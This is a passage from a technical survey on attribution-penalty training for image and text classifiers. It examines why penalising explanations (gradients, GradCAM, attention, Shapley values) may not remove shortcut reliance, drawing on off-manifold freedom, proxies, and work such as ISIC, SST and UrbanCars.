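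Other published penalties use different quantities. Rieger and colleagues' penalty uses contextual decomposition. Friedrich and colleagues' comparison includes a method that penalises GradCAM maps, which weight a convolutional layer's feature maps by the gradient of a class score. It also includes one that penalises influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect the trained model and require second derivatives. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) penalises the network's sensitivity along a direction in its hidden activations that represents the unwanted feature.

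### Moving the dependence to another logit

Penalties on the gradient of a single class's logit have a different weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. They list GradCAM among the methods that rely on individual logits. Adding $g$ does not change the gradients of the loss or of the log-probabilities.

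The ISIC patches show how this could defeat a penalty. Suppose a network's benign logit rises by 4 as a chart appears, while its malignant logit does not change. Adding $g = -4x_d$ to both makes the benign logit constant in $x_d$ and gives the malignant logit a slope of −4. The difference between them, which determines the prediction, still rises by 4, so the classifier's predictions do not change. Every training image with a chart is benign, so a penalty on the gradient of the correct class's logit, with masks only on the charts, falls to zero. The benign logit's gradient is zero at every chart strength, including those between the training values.

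Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this change is possible, but not that training produces it. They suggest that the gradients of ordinary networks look structured and informative, even though they could be arbitrary, because the logits of a trained classifier also roughly describe how likely each image is within its class. Even if that is right for ordinary training, a penalty on logit gradients pushes training towards any $g$ that cancels the marked gradient, because such a $g$ lowers the total loss.

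Training can also shrink a gradient more simply, by rescaling the logits. Halving all the logits halves their gradients and reduces a squared penalty on them to a quarter, while the predicted class stays the same on every image. Rescaling also makes the network less confident, which the label loss penalises, so the outcome depends on the weight of the gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues observe that a penalty on unnormalised importance scores smooths the whole model, because lowering the scores everywhere also lowers them on the marked region. This may explain the over-smoothing they suspected in their digit experiment. Dividing each attribution by the total for the image would remove the benefit of rescaling.

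### Penalising one explanation and measuring another

If training has lowered only the penalised score, a different attribution method may still highlight the marked feature. In their 2022 typology, Friedrich and colleagues compared explanations across methods and found that each penalty worked best on the explanation it used, which they described as overfitting to that explanation.

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tested combinations of penalties in a follow-up paper, *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (XIL stands for explanatory interactive machine learning). They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with a grey 4-by-4 square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. For each explanation method, they computed a "wrong reason" score by rescaling the positive attributions on an image to run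 from 0 to 1, applying a threshold, and taking the percentage of marked pixels above it. Because of the rescaling, shrinking the whole map does not improve the score. Negative attributions do not count, however strong.

| Wrong reason score (%) | No penalty | Gradient penalty | GradCAM penalty | Gradient, GradCAM and influence penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
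| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| GradCAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 27.9 |
| Test accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 98.3 |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of an image. None of the penalties used LIME, and its score stayed high under all of them. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting conclude that the penalised models still rely on wrong reasons, and that the penalised explanation's score alone is a poor indicator of shortcut use.

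The accuracies support only part of this conclusion. A network trained on digits without squares also reached 98.8%. The gradient-penalised network matches it on test images with random shades, so its predicted digit can hardly depend on the shade. The input gradients were roughly right here, and the LIME score of 32.1% probably overstates the network's use of the square. LIME removes whole segments of an image, which may contain more than the square. GradCAM is also coarse. With the usual 2-by-2 pooling, one cell in the second convolutional layer responds to a 14-by-14 area, a quarter of the image. The high accuracy shows that the penalty removed most of the shortcut, though it would not reveal an effect too weak to change the predicted digit.

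On the ISIC images, Friedrich and colleagues had no such check, because no method improved test accuracy there. The gradient penalty halved the wrong reason score for input gradients, from 33.2% to 16.6%, but the LIME score fell only from 63.6% to 58.9%. The contextual decomposition penalty lowered the GradCAM score from 35.2% to 5.4%, while the LIME score rose to 67.4%. Someone who looked only at GradCAM would think that this penalty had almost removed the patches from the decision, even though LIME showed no improvement.

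A penalty can also improve accuracy for reasons other than which pixels are marked. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced the correct masks on the digits with arbitrary ones, contextual decomposition still raised test accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, compared with 18.2 for correct masks. They therefore doubt the method's reliability. The gradient penalty gained 3.3 points with arbitrary masks and 19.9 with correct ones, so most of its improvement depended on marking the squares.

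### A sentiment classifier and human rationales

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, made a more detailed comparison on text. They trained classifiers to separate positive from negative film reviews, using rationales, which are the words that people regard as the reason for a label. They added an explanation loss to the label loss, defined as the mean absolute difference between the model's attributions and the rationale. This loss rewards attribution to the rationale words instead of suppressing attribution to one marked feature, so the results apply to attribution penalties only by analogy. But both methods train the model to improve an attribution score in the hope that what it relies on will change accordingly.

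The training data were 6,920 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The model was BigBird-RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer (a network that builds up a vector for each word, layer by layer, by mixing in information from the other words). Ferreira and colleagues ran 15 random seeds for each setting and used three attributions in the loss:

- **Top-layer attention** is the set of weights with which the last layer combines the word vectors for classification.
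- **Attention rollout** combines the attention weights of all layers.
- **Input × gradient** multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output for the target label.

Three further attributions were not part of the loss and served only for analysis. ALTI tracks how much each word contributes to the vectors in every layer. DecompX does the same but covers more of the network's components, and a variant of it also includes the classification head, which produces the label. The agreement score is the AUC, the probability, as a percentage, that a random rationale word gets a higher attribution than a random non-rationale word, so 50 is chance level.

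| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Joint, guiding attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Joint, guiding rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Joint, guiding input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
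| Constrained, guiding attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, guiding rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, guiding input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Joint training adds the two losses together. When Ferreira and colleagues used it to guide top-layer attention, that attention's agreement with the rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement hardly changed for either version of DecompX, and it rose by 5.5 points for ALTI, which they consider small. When they computed the agreement layer by layer, only the top layer's had changed.

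This can happen because, by a transformer's last layer, the vector at the position of "wonderful" also contains information from other words in the sentence. A high attention weight on that position therefore does not mean that the classification depends on "wonderful". The lower layers can move information from implausible words into the vectors at plausible positions, and the explanation loss does not measure this. A penalty on attention to a marked word would miss it too, since the word's top-layer attention could fall to zero after other positions had taken up its information. The "wonderful" example arose in ordinary training, but Srinivas and Fleuret note that people can also deliberately alter a model's explanations without changing its predictions.

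Guiding the other two attributions jointly had little effect even on the guided scores. The explanation loss for rollout stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that Ferreira and colleagues reached by training on the explanation loss alone. This may be because they chose the weight of the explanation loss by validation cross-entropy, which favoured classification. When they tried weights up to 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum and the label loss rose, more for rollout than for top-layer attention.

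#### Forcing the explanation loss down

Ferreira and colleagues tested what happens when the explanation loss is low by minimising the label loss subject to an upper limit on the explanation loss, set near its minimum. With attention as the guided score, the explanation loss fell to 0.034, close to the minimum of 0.030, and agreement rose to 87.6. Agreement for DecompX with the head was 57.6, slightly below that of the model trained on labels only. Classification performance did not drop. This is the clearest case in the study of training that nearly satisfies an explanation loss while another measure of reliance barely changes.

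The same constraint on rollout changed every attribution in the table. DecompX without the head went from 57.5 to 81.3 and ALTI from 59.0 to 87.9. Rollout includes all layers, so the lower layers can no longer mix in other words without raising the explanation loss. This came at a cost in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, here averaged over the two classes. Ferreira and colleagues also tested the classifiers on reviews from other sources:

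| F1 (%) | Treebank test set | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Joint, guiding attention | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 |
| Joint, guiding rollout | 94.09 | 92.72 | 94.77 | 91.88 | 84.15 |
| Joint, guiding input × gradient | 94.13 | 91.11 | 94.72 | 91.30 | 84.29 |
| Constrained, guiding attention | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
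| Constrained, guiding rollout | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |
| Constrained, guiding input × gradient | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 |

Joint training gave slightly better averages on all four outside sources. Earlier work had credited such gains to greater reliance on plausible words, but here the classifiers improved with almost no change in their DecompX attributions. The gains are uncertain. The largest, 2.09 points on Movies, is only about 1.6 times its standard error across seeds. Much of the average improvement came from fewer seeds with poor results.

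The models whose unguided attributions moved towards the rationales performed worse than the baseline on every outside source. The results for constrained input × gradient are the least reliable. Training reduced both losses for only about one seed in three, so Ferreira and colleagues trained extra models to obtain 15. Even then, the F1 on Movies had a standard deviation of 15.1. Across individual models, they found no correlation between agreement with the rationales and F1 on outside reviews.

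The attributions on outside reviews followed the same pattern, though less strongly. Ferreira and colleagues annotated 50 Yelp reviews by correcting rationales that a language model had drafted. Joint guidance of attention raised attention's agreement with these annotations from 51.9 to 69.7, while agreement for DecompX with the head went from 59.5 to 59.1. Constraining rollout raised agreement for DecompX without the head from 60.3 to 67.9. The study covers one task and one pre-trained model, so it does not show how often guided and unguided scores diverge elsewhere, though Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently.

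### If the unguided attributions are wrong

The obvious objection is that DecompX and LIME may be inaccurate. Ferreira and colleagues tested their attributions by checking how well the highest-scoring words alone support the prediction and how much the prediction weakens without them. ALTI and both versions of DecompX did best. However, they ran this test only on the model trained on labels alone, so it does not establish that DecompX describes the guided models equally well.

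Attribution methods can also disagree for reasons unrelated to reliance. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one of which takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are the same, but their integrated gradients with a baseline of zero differ, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. In Friedrich and colleagues' typology, a GradCAM map of the unpenalised digit classifier showed nothing on the decoy square, although the classifier's low test accuracy showed that it used the square.

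Because of these failures, a disagreement between two attributions does not show which one is right, but it does show that the penalised score is not sufficient evidence of what the model relies on. In the constrained attention experiment, either the model's reliance changed and DecompX failed to detect it, or reliance did not change and the attention score improved anyway. We cannot distinguish these cases using the attention weights, because the constraint would have produced high agreement in both.

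Agreement between closely related attribution methods should also be treated with caution. Integrated gradients average the input gradient, so the gradient penalty on the digits predictably took both wrong reason scores to zero. Similarly, *From Hope to Safety* checks its penalised networks with TCAV, which measures how often a small step along the unwanted feature's direction in the hidden activations raises the class score. The result was about 0.5, meaning that such a step raises the score about as often as it lowers it. The paper attributes this to its penalty on that same sensitivity, but a network with strong positive sensitivity on half the images and strong negative sensitivity on the other half would also score 0.5. The paper also found that its method gave the best trade-off between accuracy on clean and on biased images, which is more independent evidence because the penalty does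 not include that accuracy.

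## What happens on inputs unlike the training data?

Collecting more data adds points at which the penalty acts, but it does not expose hidden steps and curves if the marked feature never varies independently of a legitimate one. The penalty can then be zero on every example the data source could produce, even though the output still depends on the marked feature.

### A correlation that never breaks in training

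Suppose that the marked feature $x_2$ always equals the legitimate feature $x_1$ in the data, and that training produces the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5(x_2 - x_1)^2 .$$

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data, and a model computes $x_1 + 5(x_2 - x_1)^2$. Its gradient in $x_2$ is $10(x_2 - x_1)$, which is zero whenever the two features are equal. On the training data, the model therefore outputs $x_1$ and has the gradient $(1, 0)$, like a model that uses only $x_1$. But changing $x_2$ alone by 1 from any of these inputs changes the output by 5.

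For the skin images, let $x_1$ be 1 if the lesion looks benign and 0 if it looks malignant, let $x_2$ be 1 if the image contains a chart and 0 otherwise, and suppose the classifier labels an image "benign" when $f$ exceeds 0.5. For a malignant lesion beside a chart, $f = 5$, so the classifier labels it "benign". The ISIC archive fits this example only partly, because many of its benign images have no chart. But it contains no malignant lesion beside a chart, so its labels do not determine how a classifier should treat one.

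Integrated gradients do not help here. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the straight path to any training example runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero, so the integrated gradient of $x_2$ is also zero. A baseline of $(1, 0)$ would give $x_2$ an integrated gradient of $-5$ at the example $(1, 1)$, but to choose that baseline, a developer would have to know in advance which correlation to break.

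The smooth functions that output $x_1$ on the line and have a zero gradient in $x_2$ there are exactly those of the form

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + (x_2 - x_1)^2\, r(x_1, x_2),$$

where $r$ can be any smooth function. Setting $r = 0$ gives an invariant model, and $r = 5$ gives the model above. With $r = -5$, a benign lesion without a chart gets the output $-4$ and the label "malignant". All these models have the same label loss and the same penalty, and further examples from the same source cannot separate them, because those examples also satisfy $x_1 = x_2$.

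The penalty still rules out some bad models. Without it, $f = x_2$ would also fit the labels perfectly. Among linear models $(1-a)x_1 + a x_2$, a penalty of zero forces $a = 0$, which makes the model fully invariant to $x_2$. Close to the data, the curvature bound also limits how much $x_2$ can change the output. At $r = 5$, moving $x_2$ by 0.1 changes the output by only 0.05.

Real correlations are rarely exact, and noise allows the penalty to have an effect. If $x_2$ differs from $x_1$ by measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the squared gradient in $x_2$ averages 0.01. Ross and colleagues' usual penalty weight of 1,000 makes the average penalty 10 per example, so flattening the function would lower the loss considerably. But training only has to flatten it within a few hundredths of the line, and a malignant lesion beside a chart is much further away.

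### Which derivatives the data determine

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general result about this freedom. They assume that the data lie on a smooth manifold $S$ with $d$ dimensions, inside an input space with $D$ dimensions. At each point of $S$, choose coordinates so that the first $d$ directions run along the manifold and the rest run across it. Take any smooth function $f$ on the manifold and any smoothly varying numbers $v_{d+1}, \ldots, v_D$. Then there is a smooth function $F$ on the whole input space that equals $f$ on the manifold and has the gradient

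$$\nabla F(x) = \bigl(\nabla_1 f(x), \ldots, \nabla_d f(x),\; v_{d+1}(x), \ldots, v_D(x)\bigr) \quad \text{for } x \in S .$$

The data can thus fix a function's values and its derivatives along the manifold, but the derivatives across it stay free.

In the two-feature example, the manifold is the line $x_1 = x_2$. Every model that outputs $x_1$ on this line must satisfy $\partial f/\partial x_1 + \partial f/\partial x_2 = 1$ there, because increasing both inputs by a small amount raises the output by the same amount. The gradient can be, for example, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(3, -2)$. An attribution penalty selects $(1, 0)$, and it can do so without changing any prediction on the data.

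If $x_1$ and $x_2$ varied independently, the data would fill the plane, and no direction would lead away from the data. The model's predictions would then determine its gradient in $x_2$, and the penalty could shrink that gradient only by changing the predictions on real examples. So a low attribution is better evidence that the model ignores the marked feature when that feature varies independently in the data, though there are still gaps between training points.

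The theorem covers first derivatives. Even after a penalty has set the derivative across the line to zero, adding a term such as $5(x_2 - x_1)^2$ changes no value or first derivative on the data. The theorem shows only that such functions exist. A particular network may be unable to represent them, and training may favour simpler ones.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured where the gradients of trained networks point. They created images of handwritten digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a short list of numbers. Each image had 1,024 pixels but was generated from 10 numbers, so they could calculate the directions along the manifold exactly. A classifier's outputs on this manifold determine its derivatives in those 10 directions but leave its derivatives in the other 1,014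 unconstrained.

In an ordinary classifier, the part of the gradient along the manifold averaged 0.31 of the gradient's full length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. This share rose early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small worst-case changes, raised the share to 0.68. Training therefore influences the derivatives perpendicular to the manifold, but ordinary training leaves them large.

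High accuracy does not guarantee that the gradient's components orthogonal to the data manifold are small. Bordt and colleagues construct a classification problem whose maximum-margin classifier makes no test errors, yet its gradient lies along the manifold for nearly half of the examples and is orthogonal to it for nearly half.

### Different data, and more of the same

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call a task underspecified when several models have the same accuracy on its data but differ in other ways that matter, such as their accuracy on shifted data. They note that independent samples from one distribution cannot determine how a model should behave outside that distribution. Data from several environments, or pairs of examples that differ in a chosen respect, can help.

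In the two-feature example, adding one malignant lesion beside a chart to the training data would rule out the model with $r = 5$, because the input $(0, 1)$ with target output 0 forces $r(0, 1) = 0$. This would leave $r(1, 0)$ open, and determining it would require a benign lesion without a chart. Even a million more examples with $x_1 = x_2$ would not determine either value.

There is evidence that practical systems are open in this way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports stress tests on deep learning pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language and electronic health records. Under stress, predictors from the same pipeline behaved differently from one another. Teney and colleagues add that the models differed in their random seeds and had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. These models were trained in the ordinary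 way, so the finding does not show how much of this freedom remains under an attribution penalty.

Teney and colleagues wanted to train several models that use different features, so they pushed the models' input gradients to be orthogonal to each other. But models can satisfy this constraint with gradients that differ only in directions pointing off the manifold of natural images, in which case they give identical predictions on every natural image. A model can satisfy an attribution penalty in the same way, without changing its predictions on those images.

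### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose discarding the part of the gradient that the data don't constrain. Their method projects the gradient at each example onto the tangent space, the set of directions in which an input can move slightly while staying on the manifold. Two models that agree on the whole manifold have the same projected gradient there, even if they differ elsewhere.

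The method needs an estimate of the tangent space. If the data are dense, one can fit a flat $d$-dimensional surface through an example's nearest neighbours in the training set. With an orthonormal basis $q_1, \ldots, q_d$ of that surface, the projection is $P = \sum_i q_i q_i^T$. Anders and colleagues did this for handwritten digits and small images of clothing. CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, was too sparse, so they trained an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The reconstruction's derivatives with respect to those numbers show how images vary, and they used the $d$ strongest directions as the basis. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect the method to be difficult and computationally demanding for larger photographs.

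The estimate can also be wrong in ways that affect a marked feature. An autoencoder that blurs small details might not reproduce a chart properly, and the projection would then remove a direction in which real images vary.

On the line $x_1 = x_2$ the only tangent direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the projection gives

$$P\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

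The marked feature, $x_2$, receives half the attribution because it moves with $x_1$. It receives the same share whether $f = x_1$, which is invariant to $x_2$, or $f = x_2$, which depends only on $x_2$. The projected gradient measures how the output changes when the inputs move together, as they always do on this line, so it cannot show whether the output would change if $x_2$ moved alone, which is what invariance to $x_2$ is about.

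A penalty on the projected gradient would therefore be a poor replacement for the usual penalty. The projected gradient in $x_2$ is 0.5 for every model that outputs $x_1$ on the data, so training could reduce it only by weakening the model's response to the legitimate feature.

Teney and colleagues instead add a loss equal to the squared distance between a model's gradient and its projection. For the gradient $(1, 0)$, this loss is 0.5. It falls to zero at $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the attribution penalty on $x_2$ is 0.25 there, so the two losses conflict. Teney and colleagues would estimate the manifold from unlabelled images, ideally including the kind expected after deployment. If those images contained charts beside malignant lesions, the chart could vary separately from the lesion along the estimated manifold, and much of the conflict would disappear.

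### Do inputs off the manifold matter?

One response to the broken-correlation example is that inputs with $x_1 \neq x_2$ never occur, so a model's behaviour on them is irrelevant. Researchers have argued over this point mainly in connection with Shapley values, the averages over orderings behind SHAP. Calculating them requires the model's output at each stage of an ordering, when only a set $S$ of features is known. There are two common definitions:

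$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The off-manifold version, also called interventional, fills in the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, so it may combine a malignant lesion with a chart. The on-manifold version, also called conditional, uses only values that occur together with the known ones.

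#### The case for staying on the manifold

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that off-manifold values depend on the model's outputs for inputs it was not trained on, where its behaviour is uncontrolled. They tested this objection on artificial data with 20 features. In ordinary examples, the features were all near 0 or all near 1, while in outliers the first five were near the opposite value from the rest. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation of its output should give those five features the five largest scores. Off-manifold values, whose calculation itself created outliers by filling in features at random, failed to do so for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. On-manifold values made far fewer errors.

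In their second experiment, Frye and colleagues used something close to an attribution penalty. They trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then continued training it with a penalty on how much the output changes when only the person's recorded sex is switched. Afterwards the off-manifold Shapley value for sex was zero, but the network's accuracy was unchanged and it made the same predictions as before on over 98.5% of the data. The on-manifold value for sex also stayed similar. They conclude that off-manifold values can hide a dependence on sex, since a model can use other inputs that carry the same information.

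The high agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would also arise if recorded sex had rarely determined a prediction in the first place. The on-manifold value also doesn't show that the network infers a person's sex. Sex receives credit whenever it is correlated with something the network uses, such as working hours. Frye and colleagues show that for a model that predicts the true label probabilities, on-manifold values depend only on the relationship between features and labels in the data, so a penalty that preserves such a model's predictions could not change these values.

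#### The case for breaking correlations

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend the off-manifold version on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the program. The real features may be correlated, but one can set each number separately, and only the numbers cause the output. To find the effect of setting one number, one therefore holds it fixed and lets the others vary as they usually do, without conditioning on the fixed value.

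Their main example is $f = x_1$, where $x_1 = x_2$ in all the data and the values 0 and 1 are equally likely. At the input $(1, 1)$, the off-manifold Shapley value of $x_2$ is 0, but the on-manifold value is 0.25, although the function does not contain $x_2$. They also compared both versions on linear models, where the off-manifold version came closer to the contributions they took as correct. That test does not settle the dispute, because they defined a correct contribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which already gives a feature no credit for being correlated with another.

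An off-manifold value of zero still does not prove invariance. Applied to the same data, the scores for three models that agree on every training example are as follows, all at the input $(1, 1)$:

| Score for $x_2$ | $f = x_1$ | $f = x_2$ | $f = x_1 + 5(x_2 - x_1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Projected gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On-manifold Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
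| Off-manifold Shapley value | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in output when $x_2$ goes from 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 | +5 |

The two on-manifold scores are the same for all three models. The input gradient and the off-manifold Shapley value identify $f = x_2$, but both give $x_2$ a score of zero in the model with the squared term, just as in the invariant model. In the model with the squared term, the Shapley value is zero because it averages contributions of $+2.5$ and $-2.5$. Fixing $x_2 = 1$ first raises the average output from 0.5 to 3, because half of the filled-in inputs are $(0, 1)$, where the output is 5. Fixing it after $x_1 = 1$ lowers the average from 3.5 to 1.

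#### Which inputs will the model meet?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that off-manifold and on-manifold values suit different purposes. They prefer off-manifold values for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. In a model of loan defaults, setting the features with the highest off-manifold scores to their averages lowered the predicted risk much more than doing the same with on-manifold scores. For biology they prefer on-manifold values. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the on-manifold ranking recovered more of those 40 because it gave some credit to genes that the fitted model had left out but that were correlated with genes it used.

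On this division, whether a classifier ignores a chart is a question about the model. Chen and colleagues point out that on-manifold values can still reveal possible proxies for a sensitive feature, because they give that feature credit even when the developer has excluded it. The dispute continues. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both versions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still contrasts the position of Janzing and colleagues with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer on-manifold values for managing risk because the alternative evaluates models at points that never occur in the data.

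Part of the disagreement comes from using "off-manifold" for two kinds of input. Teney and colleagues distinguish the manifold of natural images from the smaller part of it that a training set covers. Random static, which a clinic can ignore, lies off both. A photograph of a malignant lesion beside a chart is a natural image that is missing from the training set. Conditioning on the training data excludes the photograph as well as the static. But a change in who uses charts, or when, is enough to produce photographs like this, and Nauta and colleagues' experiments with pasted patches show how badly an unpenalised classifier can do on such images.

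Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, offer a compromise that can respect this distinction. Two of them had written the earlier paper with Janzing. Their method sets features independently, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but averages only over inputs inside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\bigr],$$

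where $do$ means that one sets the features instead of observing them. The region can be the data manifold or any other set of inputs that matters to the user.

The result depends heavily on that choice. If $Z$ contains only the training inputs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the marked feature's score at $(1, 1)$ is 0.25 for all three models in the table, the same as the on-manifold value. Adding $(0, 1)$, the malignant lesion beside a chart, lowers the score to 0 for the invariant model and raises it to 1.25 for the model with the squared term. If $Z$ also includes $(1, 0)$, the benign lesion without a chart, the cancellation returns and the score is 0 for both models. A clinic will see all four combinations, so even a well-chosen region gives the feature a Shapley value of zero for the model with the squared term, although removing the chart beside a benign lesion changes that model's output by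 5.

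## Can the model recover the feature from other inputs?

In the examples so far, the output still depended on the marked feature somewhere, even if the penalty could not detect it. But a model can also stop depending on the marked input entirely and take the same information from an unmarked one. The zero attribution is then accurate, even though the predictions may be the same as before.

### A copied input

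Let the marked input $s$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the label equals $s$ throughout the training data and that an unmarked input $p$ is an exact copy of $s$. A linear model

$$f(s, p) = w_s s + w_p p$$

then outputs $(w_s + w_p)s$ on every training example, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly. The attribution penalty $\lambda w_s^2$ selects $w_s = 0$ and $w_p = 1$. Since this costs nothing in label loss, any positive $\lambda$ is enough.

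The gradient with respect to $s$ is now zero at every input, and so is the integrated gradient of $s$ for every baseline. Changing $s$ alone therefore has no effect on the output. Yet every prediction on the training data is the same as without the penalty.

The penalty does change how the model behaves when an input stops predicting the label. Suppose that ordinary training with a little weight decay splits the weight equally, and that an input which stops working keeps its variance but becomes independent of the label. The mean squared errors are then as follows, where a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1:

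| Input that stops predicting the label | No penalty ($w_s = w_p = 0.5$) | Penalty on $s$ ($w_s = 0$, $w_p = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $s$ only | 0.5 | 0 |
| $p$ only | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both, while remaining copies | 2 | 2 |

The penalty helps if only the marked input fails, does harm if only the proxy fails, and makes no difference if both fail. Inputs with a common cause, such as the habits of one clinic, are likely to fail together.

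### Noisy and scattered copies

Now let $p = s + e$, where the noise $e$ is independent of $s$ and has variance 0.25. With $w_s = 0$, the mean squared error is $(1 - w_p)^2 + 0.25\,w_p^2$, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at $w_p = 1/1.25 = 0.8$. The model therefore accounts for 80% of the label's variance without using $s$.

Unlike the exact copy, the noisy copy raises the training error, from 0 to 0.2. But a developer can interpret that increase only if they know how well the legitimate features predict the label on their own.

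Inputs that each predict $s$ weakly can predict it well together. If $s$ has variance 1 and $m$ inputs each equal $s$ plus independent noise of variance $v$, their average predicts a share $m/(m+v)$ of the variance of $s$. With $v = 4$, a single input predicts 20% and a hundred inputs predict 96%. Checking these inputs one at a time would not reveal how much they predict together.

Redundancy is also a problem when the mask covers every copy. Heo and colleagues consider $D$ marked inputs that all equal the label and one legitimate input that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. They train a linear model on examples in which random noise perturbs the marked inputs. The fitted weight is $1/(D+K)$ on each marked input and $K/(D+K)$ on the legitimate input. With $K = 10$, a single marked input has 9% of the total weight, but a thousand together have 99%, because their independent noise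 averages out.

A gradient penalty has the same weakness in a linear model. Spreading a total weight $W$ evenly over $D$ marked copies of the feature adds $\lambda D(W/D)^2 = \lambda W^2/D$ to the loss. If a patch has 5,000 colour values that all carry the same signal, a penalty weight of 1,000 restrains the total as weakly as a penalty weight of 0.2 would on a single input. Each pixel's attribution can therefore be tiny while the whole patch has a large effect.

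### Proxies in images and text

If a mask misses part of an artefact, as some of the masks for the ISIC patches do, the model can use the uncovered part as a proxy for the rest. Suppose a mask leaves out 500 of 5,000 colour values, each as poor an indicator as the inputs with $v = 4$. Together, those 500 values predict 99% of the patch signal. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring pixels share much of their noise, but a visible strip of colour is enough to identify a chart.

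Other proxies are properties of the whole photograph. Heo and colleagues observe that the benign ISIC images with a patch are consistently at a lower scale, and suggest that this may make them easier to classify even for a network that does not use the patch. A pixel mask cannot mark scale, because scale also determines the size of the lesion, and it cannot mark the tint of a clinic's lamp. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that the masks identify only the patch, not every spurious correlation, although training with them still improved results.

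Similar problems can arise in text. Suppose that a classifier for abusive comments treats the name of a religious group as a sign of abuse, and the developer penalises the attribution of that word. Comments that contain the name may also share topics, dialect and other vocabulary, and training can make the classifier rely on these instead. Pre-training makes this easier, since models such as RoBERTa learn by predicting hidden words from surrounding ones.

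### When suppressing one shortcut exposes another

A second shortcut can also replace the first without being a copy of it, as long as both predict the label. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a dataset called UrbanCars, where the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, along with an urban or country object, such as a fireplug or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently within each class, so they match each other in 90.5% of images. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the paper's supplement, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023).

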